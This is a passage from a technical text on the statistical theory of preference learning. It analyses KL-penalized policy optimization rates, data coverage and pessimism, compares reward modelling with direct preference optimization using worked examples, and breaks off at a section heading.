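The learned policy does less well on the language-model dataset, which has 50,000 comparisons and 4,096 features. Suppose both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy and the features are Gaussian. Reweighting a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean but leaves its covariance unchanged, so we don't need to know $\tilde\theta$. The squared data-norm error was about 0.46, which gives a loss of 0.116/β. The best policy gains 0.56/β over the reference, so the learned policy loses about 21% of that gain at any β. Reducing this to 5% would take about 206,000 comparisons. The calculation is not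 credible for small β, because at β = 0.1 the best policy's average reward would be more than ten standard deviations above the reference's, far beyond any response in the data.

### Where the slower rate came from

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the penalized objective earlier and obtained the slower rate. Their first algorithm for a fixed dataset combines the KL penalty with pessimism about the average feature vector of the whole policy. In the notation of the previous section, with probability at least 1−δ, it satisfies

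$$J_\beta(\pi) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \le 2\rho\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\,\phi(s,a) - v\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

for any policy π in the log-linear class. Here ρ is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid, of order $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$, and v is the reference vector. The data need to cover only the policy π. A second version penalizes each response's reward separately. Its bound is looser, but developers can pass the penalized reward directly to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

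Their decomposition also shows where the faster rate was lost. With estimated reward r̂, the loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[r^*-\hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

averaged over prompts. Earlier proofs dropped the last term and bounded the two expectations separately, each by the typical size of the reward error. But both expectations involve the same error with opposite signs, under two policies that are nearly identical, so they almost cancel. Their sum is β times the KL divergences in both directions, which is itself of order d/(βn). Dropping the last term therefore only about doubles the bound. The rate is lost by treating the two expectations separately.

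The faster rate gives a smaller guaranteed bound only with enough data. In the running example, the radius of 0.32 gives a bound of 0.128 from the theorem of Xiong and colleagues, with v equal to the reference policy's average features. To get a bound from the squared-error identity, we use that a variance never exceeds a quarter of the squared range. The error on any pair is at most 3.33 × 0.32 = 1.06, so the loss is at most 1.06²/8, or 0.14. Both bounds exceed the 0.082 that the reference policy loses without any training. With 10,000 comparisons the bounds are 0.041 and 0.014, and the ratio between them keeps growing with more data.

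### Why coverage still matters

The identity measures the error under a policy that may differ greatly from the one that produced the data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can make a response up to $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. This factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

For example, let β = 0.1 and suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference policy produces the good response once in 22,000 samples. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward produces it half the time. But 50,000 comparisons of responses drawn from the reference policy would include it four or five times, so its estimated reward would have a standard error of about 1. An error of that size in either direction loses nearly all of the gain in penalized reward over the reference policy, which is β log 2, or about 0.07.

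The penalty also doesn't prevent failure on the dataset of Zhu and colleagues on which a greedy policy never improves. With β = 1 and a uniform reference over the four responses, the penalized policy's expected loss approaches 0.18 as annotators compare b1 with b2 more and more often. The reference policy's expected loss is only 0.12, so training makes the policy worse on average. Here the failure comes from collecting comparisons in proportions very different from the reference policy's.

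### Four theorems compared

The theorems published after Xiong and colleagues' work reach the faster rate in different ways. Zhao and colleagues (2024) collect a second round of data. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use pessimism on a fixed dataset. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, but their bound has a factor that is exponential in 1/β.

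The comparison uses the squared length of each response's features, measured from the reference policy's average for the same prompt and in the norm defined by the inverse of the reference policy's feature covariance. D² is the largest of these squared lengths, D*² is their average under the best policy, and C is the largest ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. L is the length in the bound of Xiong and colleagues. The table omits constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the reward range. The last three papers allow general reward functions, and for linear rewards their complexity measure is of order d.

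| Theorem | Data must cover | Comparisons for a loss of ε | Lower bound | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, fixed data | the policy used for comparison | dL²/ε² | none | yes |
| Zhao and colleagues (2024), two rounds | every response | dD²/β² + d/(βε) | smaller of d/(βε) and d/ε² | no |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025), fixed data | the best penalized policy | dD*²/(βε) | smaller of dC/(βε) and dC²/ε² | yes |
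| Wu and colleagues (2025), fixed data | the reference policy | d·exp(2/β)/(βε) | none | no |

The worst-case lower bounds confirm that 1/ε is the best possible rate for a fixed β and small ε.

### A second round of comparisons

The two-round algorithm first collects comparisons between responses from the reference policy. It then fits a reward, computes the penalized policy, and uses that policy to generate the responses for the second round. The final fit uses the comparisons from both rounds.

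The first round only has to bring the reward error below β on every response. Once it does, the first-round policy, the final policy and every policy between them differ by a factor of at most e⁴ in the probability they give any response. The second round therefore covers the policy in the squared-error identity, and D² affects only the size of the first round. This is a theoretical argument for collecting new comparisons on an updated model's responses, as developers already do.

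For linear rewards, the theorem still requires at least about d²/β² comparisons in the first round, because D² is at least d. With 4,096 features and β = 0.1, that is 1.7 billion comparisons, ignoring constants. The second-round term is larger only when ε is below β/d, which is 0.000024 in this case. The requirement is so large because the proof controls the error on every response at once. For preference data, both terms also contain a factor of $e^B$ if rewards range from 0 to B, for the same reason that γ appears in the maximum-likelihood bound.

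Zhao and colleagues (2024) also prove a version that assumes no policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference makes any response more than $C_{\mathrm{local}}$ times as likely as the reference does. It needs on the order of $C_{\mathrm{local}}\,d/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons. The coverage factor $C_{\mathrm{local}}$ now multiplies the main term, and they leave open whether this can be avoided.

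### What pessimism adds

Under the penalty, overestimating a reward can cause far more suboptimality than underestimating it. Suppose every response has a true reward of 0, β = 0.1, and the reference policy produces one response once in 1,000 attempts. If the fit overestimates that response's reward by 1, the learned policy produces it 96% of the time and has a suboptimality of 0.64. If the fit underestimates the reward by 1, the policy almost never produces the response and has a suboptimality of 0.0001.

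The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues (2025) takes advantage of this by subtracting a confidence margin from each response's estimated reward before reweighting the reference policy. With high probability, every reward error Δ is then zero or negative (up to a term that depends only on the prompt). Let $\pi_t$ be the policy for a reward a fraction t of the way from the true reward to the pessimistic one. The derivative of the mean squared error along this path is

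$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta^2] = \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(\Delta^2,\Delta) \le 0,$$

because the square of a quantity that is never positive falls as the quantity rises. In other words, the policy moves away from the responses whose rewards it underestimates most. The mean squared error is therefore largest at t = 0, under the best policy, so the loss is at most $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[\Delta^2]/\beta$. We no longer need the data to cover the policies in between.

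The lower bound uses problems like the one with the rare good response. The reference policy gives one response probability 1/C, and that response's reward is just high enough for the best policy to choose it about half the time. Whether the reward is slightly above or below that level matters a great deal, but only a fraction 1/C of the data helps determine which, so some dependence on C is unavoidable.

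The two bounds still don't match exactly, as Zhao and colleagues (2025) note. They construct one linear problem where D*² is of order dC and another where D*² stays constant while C grows without limit. Even when the best policy is close to the reference, D*² is about d, so the upper bound is of order d²/(βε), while the squared-error identity suggests d/(βε). The extra factor of d comes from requiring the confidence margin to hold for each response separately.

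*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) studies responses that share no features. It likewise describes coverage of every policy as a strong assumption and pessimism as provably beneficial under the KL penalty.

### Using the plain estimate

Wu and colleagues (2025) call their method greedy sampling because it puts the maximum-likelihood reward directly into the exponential formula, without a confidence margin. The resulting policy is random, unlike the greedy policy of the previous section.

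A shorter argument than theirs follows from the identity. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy. No policy in the class makes a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does, so the variance of the reward error under any such policy is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times its variance under the reference. That reference variance is half the squared data norm, using the population covariance $\bar\Sigma$. Hence

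$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi) \le \frac{e^{1/\beta}}{4\beta}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2_{\bar\Sigma}.$$

This has half the exponent of the published theorem, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,C_{\mathrm{data}}\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons when there are N candidate reward functions. $C_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the largest ratio between the probability that the reference policy generates a pair and how often that pair appears in the data. Before the factors for data coverage, model size and ε, the requirement is 121 at β = 1 and 79 billion at β = 0.1. A fixed coverage condition and a rate of 1/ε are therefore compatible with an unusable bound.

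The method also works when the algorithm chooses comparisons as it learns. In each round, it generates one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, asks for a label, and refits. The total loss over T rounds is at most of order

$$e^{1/\beta}\,d_E\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $d_E$, the eluder dimension, measures how often a new comparison can still be surprising after the earlier ones. Logarithmic growth is what we'd expect from a loss of order 1/t in round t. (For linear rewards, $d_E$ itself grows like d log T, which adds another logarithm.) Xiong and colleagues instead choose the second response from a policy that differs from the current one in the most uncertain directions, unless the existing data already have good coverage.

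In simulations with six responses and 25-parameter linear rewards, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the plain estimate did almost as well as methods that add an exploration bonus, although its total loss was slightly higher in later rounds. They used β = 1, where $e^{1/\beta}$ is only 2.7, so the experiment doesn't show how the plain estimate performs when the penalty is weak.

### Returning to the true reward

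A policy can have a small loss in the penalized objective and still have an average reward well below the highest possible. In the running example with β = 1, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has an average reward of 0.66, while always choosing a1 gives 1.

The learned policy's true reward doesn't converge at the faster rate either. At 1,000 comparisons it varies around 0.66 with a standard deviation of about 0.016, three times the expected penalized loss. These variations are proportional to the reward error, not to its square. They nearly cancel in the penalized objective because a policy with a higher true reward also has a larger KL penalty.

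To recover a guarantee for the true reward, we can shrink β as the dataset grows. Take any policy π whose average KL divergence from the reference is K. By the definition of the penalized objective, the learned policy's true reward falls short of that of π by at most

$$\beta K + \big[J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Suppose the second term is at most a/(βn), where a includes the number of features and the coverage factor. The best choice is $\beta = \sqrt{a/(Kn)}$, which makes the total $2\sqrt{aK/n}$. This is the $1/\sqrt n$ rate again, so reaching a true-reward loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. The lower bounds in the table also show that the penalty no longer makes the problem easier once β is smaller than about ε.

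This argument needs a coverage factor that stays bounded as β shrinks, but the factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ in the plain-estimate theorem grows without limit. Keeping that factor below n requires β to stay above 2/log n, so the resulting bound decreases only like K/log n. Going from one million to four million comparisons would reduce the bound by 9%, while a $1/\sqrt n$ rate would halve it.

With a small β, the squared-error approximation also needs more comparisons to become accurate. In the running example with β = 0.1 and 1,000 comparisons, the approximation gives an expected loss of 0.0016 when it uses the covariance under the best policy. The actual expected loss is about 0.01, because errors in the reward are often larger than β and the learned policy sometimes puts most of its weight on a2, whose average true reward is about 0.02 below that of a1.

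The greedy policy does even better in this example, with a shortfall of 0.006. With 10,000 comparisons it would almost never choose the wrong response. Its $\sqrt{d/n}$ bound applies to the hardest problems, where the reward gap is about the size of the estimation error. For a fixed problem with a clear gap and good coverage, its shortfall can shrink much faster than $1/n$.

### Other divergences

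Developers can replace the KL divergence with another f-divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}f(x_a)$, where $x_a = \pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$ and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The usual KL penalty has f(x) = x log x. The best policy is no longer an exponential reweighting in general, but the same second-order argument works. The loss becomes the weighted variation of the reward error, divided by 2β, with each response weighted by

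$$w_a = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}{f''(x_a)},$$

again under a policy between the learned one and the best one.

The weights show which responses the data have to cover. The table below lists them for four divergences. It also lists the probability that the best policy produces the good response in the earlier example, where β = 0.1 and the reference produces that response once in 22,000 attempts.

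| Penalty | f(x) | Weight on a response's error | Probability of the rare good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (reverse) | x log x | π | 50% |
| Chi-squared | (x−1)²/2 | π_ref, if π > 0 | 0.05% |
| Chi-squared mixed with KL | x log x + (x−1)² | π/(1+2x) | 0.02% |
| Forward KL | −log x | π²/π_ref | 90% |

With the chi-squared penalty, the error matters only on responses the reference policy produces, so comparisons drawn from that policy cover the responses that matter. This explains a second theorem by Zhao and colleagues (2025), which shows that if f″ is at least α > 0 everywhere, about d/(αβε) comparisons from the reference policy are enough, without pessimism or any further coverage condition. They also prove a matching lower bound. The mixed penalty satisfies the condition on f″ with α = 2. The ordinary KL penalty doesn't, because its f″ is 1/x, which approaches zero as the ratio x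 grows.

The difference appeared in simulations that used numerical rewards instead of comparisons, with 100 responses, 20 features and three reference policies. With the KL penalty, even in large samples, the loss depended on how well the reference policy covered good responses. With the chi-squared penalty, the losses for the three reference policies became nearly equal.

A policy trained with a chi-squared penalty doesn't need coverage, but it also can't take advantage of it. For rewards between 0 and 1, the policy is never more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as the reference to produce a given response. It avoids errors about rare responses by hardly ever producing them, even when they are good.

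Forward KL has the opposite problem because it can make a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely, and its weights emphasize those responses. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) nevertheless proves a rate of 1/ε for fixed datasets that cover the best policy. Its algorithm uses pessimism, but the argument that the error is largest under the best policy fails for forward KL, so the proof can't rely on it.

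Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the theory to comparisons collected during training. Their results cover a broad class of divergences, including all those in the table except pure chi-squared, which can give some responses a probability of exactly zero. One algorithm adds an exploration bonus to the estimated reward, the reverse of pessimism, and needs no existing data with good coverage. Its total loss over T rounds is at most of order

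$$\frac{c_f}{\beta}\,d_E\,\log(NT/\delta), \qquad c_f = \max\frac{1}{x f''(x)},$$

where the maximum runs over the ratios x that the policies can reach. This constant is 1 for KL and below 1 for the mixed penalty. For forward KL it equals the largest ratio itself, so the bound can be very loose.

A second algorithm in the paper doesn't compute a bonus. In up to half of the rounds, it samples both responses in proportion to the weights $w_a$, which are largest where an error in the reward would change the policy most. In the other rounds, it tilts these weights towards high estimated rewards for one response and towards low ones for the other, in case the current estimates are badly wrong. For large T, the final policy's loss is at most a constant times d/T with high probability, which agrees with the squared-error identity. This guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't give a sufficient number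 of comparisons.

In simulations with 25 features and 10 responses, the second algorithm performed best, and sampling from the plain estimate was again competitive. The mixed penalty also gave smaller losses than KL, as expected from the constants. But each loss is measured relative to the best policy under its own penalty, and the mixed penalty keeps that policy closer to the reference, so a smaller loss doesn't show that the learned policy has a higher true reward.

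## Reward modelling and direct preference optimization compared

The methods so far first fit a reward to the comparisons, then find a policy that scores well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. For linear rewards and log-linear policies, the two approaches can give exactly the same policy, so any statistical difference between them has to come from a specific departure from that case.

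### DPO is also a logistic regression

Solving the formula for the best penalized policy for its reward r gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives DPO by substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood. DPO then chooses the policy that maximizes

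$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_i^+\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^+\mid s_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_i^-\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^-\mid s_i)}\right),$$

where $a_i^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $a_i^-$ the other one. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implied reward.

Now let the policy be log-linear, with features ψ and parameter w:

$$\pi_w(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\langle w,\psi(s,a)\rangle}}{Z_w(s)}.$$

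The implied reward difference between a and b is $\beta\langle w, \psi(s,a)-\psi(s,b)\rangle$. Like the reward fit, DPO is therefore a logistic regression on feature differences. Its coefficient vector is $\beta w$.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, leave the factor π_ref out of their policy class. Their loss then contains the difference in log reference probabilities as an offset, which they treat as an extra variable in a regression with $d_P+1$ dimensions. But the offset's coefficient is known, so only $d_P$ coefficients need to be estimated.

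### When the two methods give the same policy

Suppose both methods use the same comparisons and the same features, φ = ψ, with no restriction on the parameters. The reward fit maximizes ℓ(θ), and DPO maximizes ℓ(βw). As w ranges over all vectors, so does βw, and the two maxima satisfy

$$\hat w = \hat\theta/\beta.$$

The second step of reward modelling turns $\hat\theta$ into the policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\langle\hat\theta,\phi\rangle/\beta)$. This policy is $\pi_{\hat w}$, so reward modelling and direct preference optimization produce the same policy on every dataset. If the likelihood has several maxima, each maximizer $\hat\theta$ corresponds to a maximizer $\hat w$.

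In the running example, the reward fit was (1.000, 0.490). With β = 1 and a uniform reference, both methods give a0, a1 and a2 probabilities of 0.187, 0.508 and 0.305. With β = 0.1, the DPO parameter is (10.0, 4.9), which describes the same reward.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, likewise find no difference in sample complexity between the two methods for linear rewards. They also prove that, for arbitrary model classes with unlimited data, the methods agree if the reward class contains exactly the implied rewards of the policy class, up to terms that depend only on the prompt.

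It's easy to break the equivalence by accident by using the same settings for both methods. A limit of B on the length of θ corresponds to a limit of B/β on the length of w. A ridge penalty on w is 1/β² times as strong as the same penalty on θ, or 100 times as strong at β = 0.1. With the same learning rate, gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the implied reward only β² times as fast, so stopping both fits after the same number of steps can leave DPO much further from convergence. Rescaling the settings removes these differences.

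### When the reward needs fewer features

Nika and colleagues let the reward have $d_R$ features and the policy $d_P$, and assume that the policy features can express the reward. Leaving out constants, logarithms, the curvature constant and regularization terms, their bounds on the loss in true reward are

$$\text{reward modelling: } \beta K + \Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \beta K + \Lambda_P^2\,\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

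K is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. The factors $\Lambda_R^2$ and $\Lambda_P^2$ are one over the smallest eigenvalue of each data covariance, after adding λI. (The printed DPO theorem has $\Lambda_P$ without the square, but its proof needs the square.)

They conclude that when the two dimensions are equal, reward modelling does better in small samples and DPO does better in large ones. DPO can't use β = 0, because its bound would be infinite. The best β is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives DPO a bound of the same order.

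The equivalence result shows that these bounds can't support the first conclusion. With 4,096 shared features, β = 0.1 and the coverage factors ignored, the statistical terms at 50,000 comparisons are 0.29 for reward modelling and 0.82 for DPO. At 5 million, they are 0.029 and 0.008. The order reverses at about 410,000 comparisons, although both methods return the same policy at every sample size.

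The difference comes from the proofs. For DPO, Nika and colleagues use the smoothness of the penalized objective, which leads to a squared error. For reward modelling, they bound the reward error directly, as proofs did before the faster rate was found. The squared-error identity for penalized policies applies to both methods and gives each a loss of order d/(βn) when the data cover the relevant policies.

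Nika and colleagues support the slower rate for reward modelling with a lower bound from Zhu and colleagues. But that bound concerns true reward without a penalty and applies to every method that learns from the comparisons, including DPO, so it can't show that reward modelling is worse.

The DPO bound is also loose when β is small. As β shrinks, the log-linear DPO policy approaches the greedy policy for the fitted reward. In the running example, the greedy policy loses only about 0.006 on average, but the DPO term $d/(\beta n)$ equals 2 at β = 0.001.

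The same thing happens with their optimization results. With matching constants and starting points, gradient descent produces the same sequence of implied rewards for reward modelling and DPO, because their learning rate for DPO is proportional to 1/β², which cancels the slowdown described above. Yet their stated rates differ. After t steps, the error shrinks like $(1-1/n)^t$ for the reward fit and $(1-\beta/n)^t$ for the DPO fit. At these rates, with n = 50,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, halving the error would take about 35,000 steps for the reward and 350,000 for DPO.

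The two methods differ meaningfully when $d_R$ is smaller than $d_P$. The earlier Fisher-information bound implies that the large-sample squared error of an unrestricted DPO fit is at least $4d_P/n$. Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $d_P/(\beta n)$ on DPO's penalized loss for suitable features.

For example, suppose the reward depends on 256 known features and the policy has 4,096. On the earlier language-model dataset of 50,000 comparisons, DPO still loses about 21% of the possible penalized gain, while reward modelling loses only 1.3%. But the developer can also give DPO only the 256 known features, and then the methods agree again. The advantage comes from knowing which features matter, and fitting a separate reward model is only one way to use that knowledge.

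Nika and colleagues extend their bounds to sequential problems with deterministic transitions, where they expect policies to need more dimensions than rewards. A policy has to represent the long-run value of each action, while the reward can be simple. The sequential setting is closer to how language models work, since they choose one token at a time.

### When the features can't express the reward

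Suppose the true reward differs from the best linear reward by at most ε_app on every response. Nika and colleagues add a constant 2ε_app to the bound for reward modelling, and more data doesn't reduce it. For DPO they add the smaller of 2ε_app and a term of order

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{w^*}\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta),$$

where $\pi_{w^*}$ is the best log-linear policy and $\pi^*_\beta$ is the best penalized policy. If the divergence stays bounded, they argue, a β of order $1/\sqrt n$ makes this term disappear as n grows.

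However, they also assume that the best penalized policy is log-linear in the policy features. The divergence is then zero, and DPO's advantage is that ψ can express something φ can't. Without this assumption, reducing β does not reliably help.

An example from Shi and colleagues shows why. Three responses, c1, c2 and c3, have rewards 1, 1 and 0, and the features of c3 are the average of the other two. Every linear reward model therefore scores c3 halfway between c1 and c2. Annotators prefer c1 to c3 73% of the time, and c2 to c3 just as often. If they compare all pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, because raising c1 above c3 lowers c2 below it. With a uniform reference policy, the resulting policy is also uniform and loses a third of a unit of reward, regardless of β or the number of labels. The same is true of log-linear DPO.

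The methods differ if only one of the two model classes has this limitation. The table gives the example's penalized objective for β = 0.1 and unlimited data. "Any" means the class can fit the three responses freely, and "linear" means the reward of c3, or its log probability relative to the reference, must lie halfway between those of the other two responses.

| Reward class | Policy class | Reward modelling | DPO |
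|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Any | Linear | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Linear | Any | 0.667 | 0.960 |
| Linear | Linear | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The reference policy scores 0.667. When only the policy class is limited, reward modelling learns the correct rewards and then finds the best available policy, which almost always chooses c1 (or, equally well, c2). DPO instead fits the choice rates and ends up at the reference policy. When only the reward class is limited, the reward model loses the information that c3 is worse, and policy optimization can't recover it.

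The second row depends on exact optimization. By symmetry, the gradient of the true objective is zero at the reference policy, so a gradient method that starts exactly there would not move without noise.

Shi and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. Reward modelling is never worse than DPO if only the policy class is misspecified, and DPO is never worse if only the reward class is. If both are misspecified and one class is larger than the other, either method can perform better. These separations are exact, unlike the comparison of upper bounds, because they come from examples in which both methods have unlimited data. They depend on giving the two methods different model classes, so they are evidence about which class to make larger.

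### Sparse rewards and next-token policies

DPO's formula holds for the best policy among all possible policies, as the derivation in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also assumes. A language model produces that policy through a series of next-token probabilities, which can be more complicated than the reward.

To see how, suppose a response has two tokens, and the reward is 1 if the second token is good and 0 otherwise. Under the reference policy, a good second token follows A half the time and B a tenth of the time. With β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of A by a factor proportional to

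$$0.5\,e^{2} + 0.5 = 4.19,$$

and that of B by a factor proportional to $0.1\,e^2 + 0.9 = 1.64$. The first token therefore has to favour A by a factor of 2.6 relative to the reference, even though the reward doesn't depend on the first token at all. In general, each token's log probability must reflect both its own reward and a soft value, β times the log of the average exponentiated reward (divided by β) of what may follow.

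Shi and colleagues use this to construct a problem with a sparse reward and a dense policy. Responses again have two tokens. Only k of the reward's d first-token weights are nonzero, but the soft value of the second token adds a dense vector to the policy's first-token weights. Each comparison is between two responses that repeat a single token, and both methods are given the second token's true weights.

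For the average squared error in reward differences, they prove the following rates:

| Method | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fit with at most k nonzero weights | $k\log d/n$ | not given |
| Reward fit with an ℓ1 penalty | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | not given |
| DPO, maximum likelihood | $d/n$ | $d/n$ |

The lower bound holds for any estimator of the DPO parameter, but only once n is of order d² log d, because the smallest eigenvalue in the construction is of order 1/d. With 4,096 features, that is about 140 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

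At that size, only the fit limited to k nonzero weights has a proven advantage over DPO. With k = 200, its bound is about 2.5 times smaller than DPO's, but this estimator is infeasible at that scale. The ℓ1 penalty is feasible, but its bound is more than 100 times DPO's lower bound at 140 million comparisons, and the ratio grows with n. So the theorem does not prove for any sample size that a practical reward fit beats DPO.

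The corresponding result for policies is weaker still. Shi and colleagues show that the penalized loss is at most of order $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$ for reward modelling with the infeasible estimator, and at least of order $d^2/n$ for DPO. At 140 million comparisons and $k = 200$, these bounds are 0.22 and 0.12, so they do not show that reward modelling does better. With a much sparser reward, $k = 20$, the upper bound for reward modelling is below the lower bound for DPO between about 140 and 410 million comparisons, again ignoring constants.

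The comparison also depends on what information each method may use. In the construction, the developer can compute the dense vector from the feature map and the reference policy, and the reward fit uses it. DPO could use it too, by penalizing departures from the dense vector instead of from zero, and the sparse rates would then apply to DPO as well. The lower bound excludes this option by assuming that the dense part is unknown.

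I still think the construction identifies something important about language models, which is that computing soft values requires many sampled continuations but no human labels. Reward modelling leaves this computation to the reinforcement learning stage, which can generate as many samples as the developer can pay for. Ordinary DPO has to learn the values from the labelled comparisons. Where the reward is simpler than the policy, reward modelling should therefore need fewer labels, though the available theorems don't show how many fewer.

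### What new samples and other penalties add

DPO can also fail because its loss depends only on the probabilities of the compared responses. In the running example, suppose we delete the 100 comparisons of a2 and allow any policy. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of a1's probability to a0's. A policy that chooses a2 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% between a1 and a0 in the right ratio fits the remaining comparisons as well as any other policy.

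Unlabelled samples from the policy can help here. We can use them to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference and add a small penalty on it to the DPO loss. The penalty selects the policy closest to the reference among those that fit the comparisons equally well. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, that policy chooses a2 36% of the time. The KL penalty in ordinary reward modelling also uses unlabelled samples, but the reward model still has to give a2 some score.

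Only labels on new samples can show whether a2 is good. According to Shi and colleagues, *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that an iterative online version of DPO needs weaker coverage conditions than DPO on a fixed dataset. This fits the two-round analysis of penalized policies, where comparisons of an updated model's responses covered the policies that mattered.

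The choice of new pairs can also bring DPO closer to the true objective. Let Δ* and Δ̂ be the true and implied reward differences for a pair. DPO's gradient contains σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ̂), which is approximately σ′(Δ̂)(Δ* − Δ̂), while the gradient of the penalized objective contains Δ* − Δ̂ without the slope. Shi and colleagues therefore analyse a sampler, PILAF, that chooses pairs in proportion to

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\pi(b\mid s)}{\sigma'(\hat\Delta)}.$$

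The slopes cancel, and to first order DPO follows the gradient of the true penalized objective.

The approximation works best when rewards have a small range and the policy is already nearly right. If true rewards range from 0 to 1 and every implied difference is within 0.1 of the truth, the theorem limits the relative error in each pair's weight to 5%. For rewards from 0 to 4, the limit is 60%. No policy in a misspecified class can make the errors in the implied differences arbitrarily small, so the guarantee is weakest under misspecification, where it would be most useful. Shi and colleagues give one example where online DPO with this sampler does no better than ordinary DPO, and another where online sampling from the current policy beats both ordinary DPO and reward modelling.

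Another approach to poor coverage is to modify the KL penalty. χPO (Huang et al., 2024) adds a chi-squared term to DPO's penalty. According to *Beyond RLHF* (2025), χPO achieves optimal sample complexity under single-policy coverage.

In the derivation of DPO with an f-divergence penalty, the implied reward is βf′(x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where x is the ratio π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s). The part that depends on the response is β log x for KL and β(log x + 2x) for the mixed KL and chi-squared penalty. At β = 0.1, making a response 22,000 times as likely as under the reference requires an implied reward of about 1 with KL, but about 4,400 with the mixed penalty. The mixed penalty therefore protects against overestimated rewards for responses that are rare under the reference.

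This protection comes from the penalty, which reward modelling can also use. Fitting a linear reward and then finding the best policy under the mixed penalty gives the same result as the modified DPO, provided the policy class matches the reward class. In that class, the modified DPO fit is still a logistic regression in the reward parameter, but with ordinary log-linear policies it isn't, because the implied reward is no longer linear in w.

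### Experiments with language models

Nika and colleagues report no experiments. Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model that they first fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward and ran every experiment with three random seeds.

They compared reward modelling with online DPO while varying the model classes. For reward modelling, they either used the true reward or trained a weak reward model, adjusting only its last block and linear head. They trained either the whole policy or only the second half of its blocks. As predicted, reward modelling did better with the true reward and a restricted policy, and DPO did better with the weak reward model and a full policy. When both the reward model and the policy were restricted, DPO did better, which they attribute to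 the reward model being especially weak.

One experiment used the true reward and a full policy, and multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 or 4. Reward modelling had a clear advantage at the largest scale, as expected from the approximation error in online DPO. Because reward modelling used the true reward function, the result doesn't show how many labels a reward model needs.

A separate experiment on sample size compared explicit reward models with DPO policies, each trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons labelled for either overall quality or safety. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. The explicit reward models had the advantage on both kinds of label as the datasets got smaller. This is consistent with rewards being easier to learn than policies, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the reason. Both methods trained many layers, so the bounds for fixed features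 don't apply.

Shi and colleagues also review larger experiments by other groups. They report that Razin and colleagues (2026) found that DPO learned rewards less well than explicit reward models did in experiments with Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and that Swamy and colleagues (2026) found that collecting comparisons online barely improved DPO with Pythia 1.4B. They also cite an experiment with Tülu 2 models, in which reward modelling outperformed DPO when the reward model was good, and the original DPO experiments, in which DPO outperformed PPO when PPO used a fairly weak reward model. The quality of the reward model could explain much of the disagreement between these results, though the experiments also differed in data, tasks and training procedures.

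### Which method to choose

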